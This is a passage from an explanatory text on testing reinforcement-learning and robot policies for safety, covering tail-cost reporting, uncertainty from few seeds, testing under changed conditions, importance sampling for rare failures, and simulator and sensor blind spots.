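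A useful safety report gives the return, the mean cost, a measure of tail cost such as CVaR or the catastrophe rate, and the share of seeds that break the limit. That share is uncertain when estimated from only a few seeds. If none of three seeds breaks the limit, up to 63% of future seeds still could, at 95% confidence. If none of ten does, the figure is 26%.

### Changed conditions

A test under typical conditions can miss a problem that occurs only in unusual ones. If 1% of a robot's runs take place on wet floors, a test of 3,000 runs includes about 30 of these. Even if none of the 30 fails, the failure rate on wet floors could be almost 10%.

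The engineer therefore has to test important conditions separately, with enough episodes for each. These should include changes to the dynamics (such as friction and the weight of the load), changes to the sensors (such as extra noise or missing readings), and unusual starting positions. An average over all these tests would depend on how often each condition is assumed to occur, so the engineer should report the failure rate for each condition separately.

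*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) deliberately tests its policy under conditions that differ from training. In three navigation tasks, training layouts were concentrated near the centre of the map and test layouts near the edge. In two running tasks, the test used speed limits that hadn't occurred in training. The policy keeps updating a Lagrange multiplier on predicted cost after training, which lowered the mean cost in all five tasks but lowered the final return in four. The multiplier starts at zero, so it doesn't protect the first episode in a new environment. Testers should therefore report early episodes separately for any policy that adapts this way.

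Policies trained on varied simulated conditions still need to be tested on the real system. Han and Feng (2026) point out in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* that these policies can break safety limits if the real system behaves in ways the simulator doesn't model.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies how to combine a few real tests, which are expensive, with many simulated ones. An engineer can run the same situations on the real robot and in simulation, then use the differences to correct the simulated average. The correction remains uncertain for rare failures. If 100 matched tests show no disagreement about whether the robot fails, the simulator could still be wrong in up to 3% of situations.

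CVaR is even more sensitive to simulator errors. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) bounds CVaR when the real and simulated cost distributions differ by at most a known amount. If their cumulative probabilities can differ by half a percentage point, half of the worst 1% of real episodes could have the largest possible cost, whatever the simulated results were.

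### Finding rare failures with fewer episodes

Most episodes in an ordinary test cover situations that the policy handles well. In a study by He and colleagues, a simulated walking robot failed in about 3.6 out of 10,000 episodes. At that rate, it would take around 280,000 episodes to see 100 failures, which is enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 20%.

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the test and then corrects for the change:

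estimated failure rate = (1/N) · Σ over failed episodes of P(x)/q(x)

Here N is the number of test episodes, P(x) is the probability of condition x in real use and q(x) is its probability in the test.

Suppose a robot meets an oil patch in 1 in every 1,000 runs, fails in half of the runs with oil and never fails otherwise. The true failure rate is 0.0005. If the engineer puts oil in half of 1,000 test runs, about 250 will fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0005. Its typical error is about 5%, and an ordinary test would need roughly 670,000 runs to be as accurate.

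The method works only if the engineer knows P(x) and includes every condition that can cause a failure. Even then, its estimate can be badly wrong if the test concentrates on the wrong conditions. Suppose the robot also fails in one out of 1,000 runs on clean floors, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true failure rate is then 0.0015. There is a 61% chance that none of the 500 test runs on clean floors will show this failure, in which case the estimate stays near 0.0005 and still appears precise.

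If the engineer doesn't know which conditions are dangerous, a learned model can predict them. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) draws starting conditions as they would occur in real use, keeps each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability, and simulates only those it keeps. It keeps a condition with a predicted 1% chance of failure one time in ten, and one with a 0.01% chance one time in 100. But if the model wrongly predicts a zero chance of failure for a condition, that condition is never tested.

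He and colleagues prevent this by choosing some test conditions without the model. If a tenth of the test conditions come from the real distribution, no condition has a weight above 10. But if the test changes the disturbances at every step, the weights for the steps multiply. A weight of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives the episode a weight of about 13,800, so a single failure could dominate the estimate.

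*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses algorithms that resemble reinforcement learning to learn which disturbances to apply in each state. It also combines several sampling distributions, because a policy may fail in several ways and a single distribution could miss some of them.

Engineers can use the failures they find to retrain the policy, but they must then test the new policy, including under ordinary conditions. He and colleagues illustrate this with a small classifier. Training it on ten kinds of exception instead of one raised its accuracy on the other nine kinds from 45% to 77%. But this left room for fewer kinds of ordinary example, and accuracy on ordinary cases fell from 92% to 71%.

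### What the simulator and the cost leave out

Running more simulated episodes can't bound the rate of a failure that the simulator can't produce, such as a skid on a wet floor when every simulated floor is dry. Importance sampling doesn't help, because it can only increase the frequency of conditions that the simulator already includes.

If a bumper sensor registers only one collision in five, the true collision rate could be as high as about 1 in 200, rather than 1 in 1,000, after 3,000 episodes without a recorded collision. To make this correction, the engineer first has to measure how often the sensor misses a collision. People can check this by watching a random sample of the episodes recorded as collision-free. If they find no collisions in 300 of them, up to 1% of such episodes could still contain one. They would have to watch about 3,000 to support a claim of 1 in 1,000.
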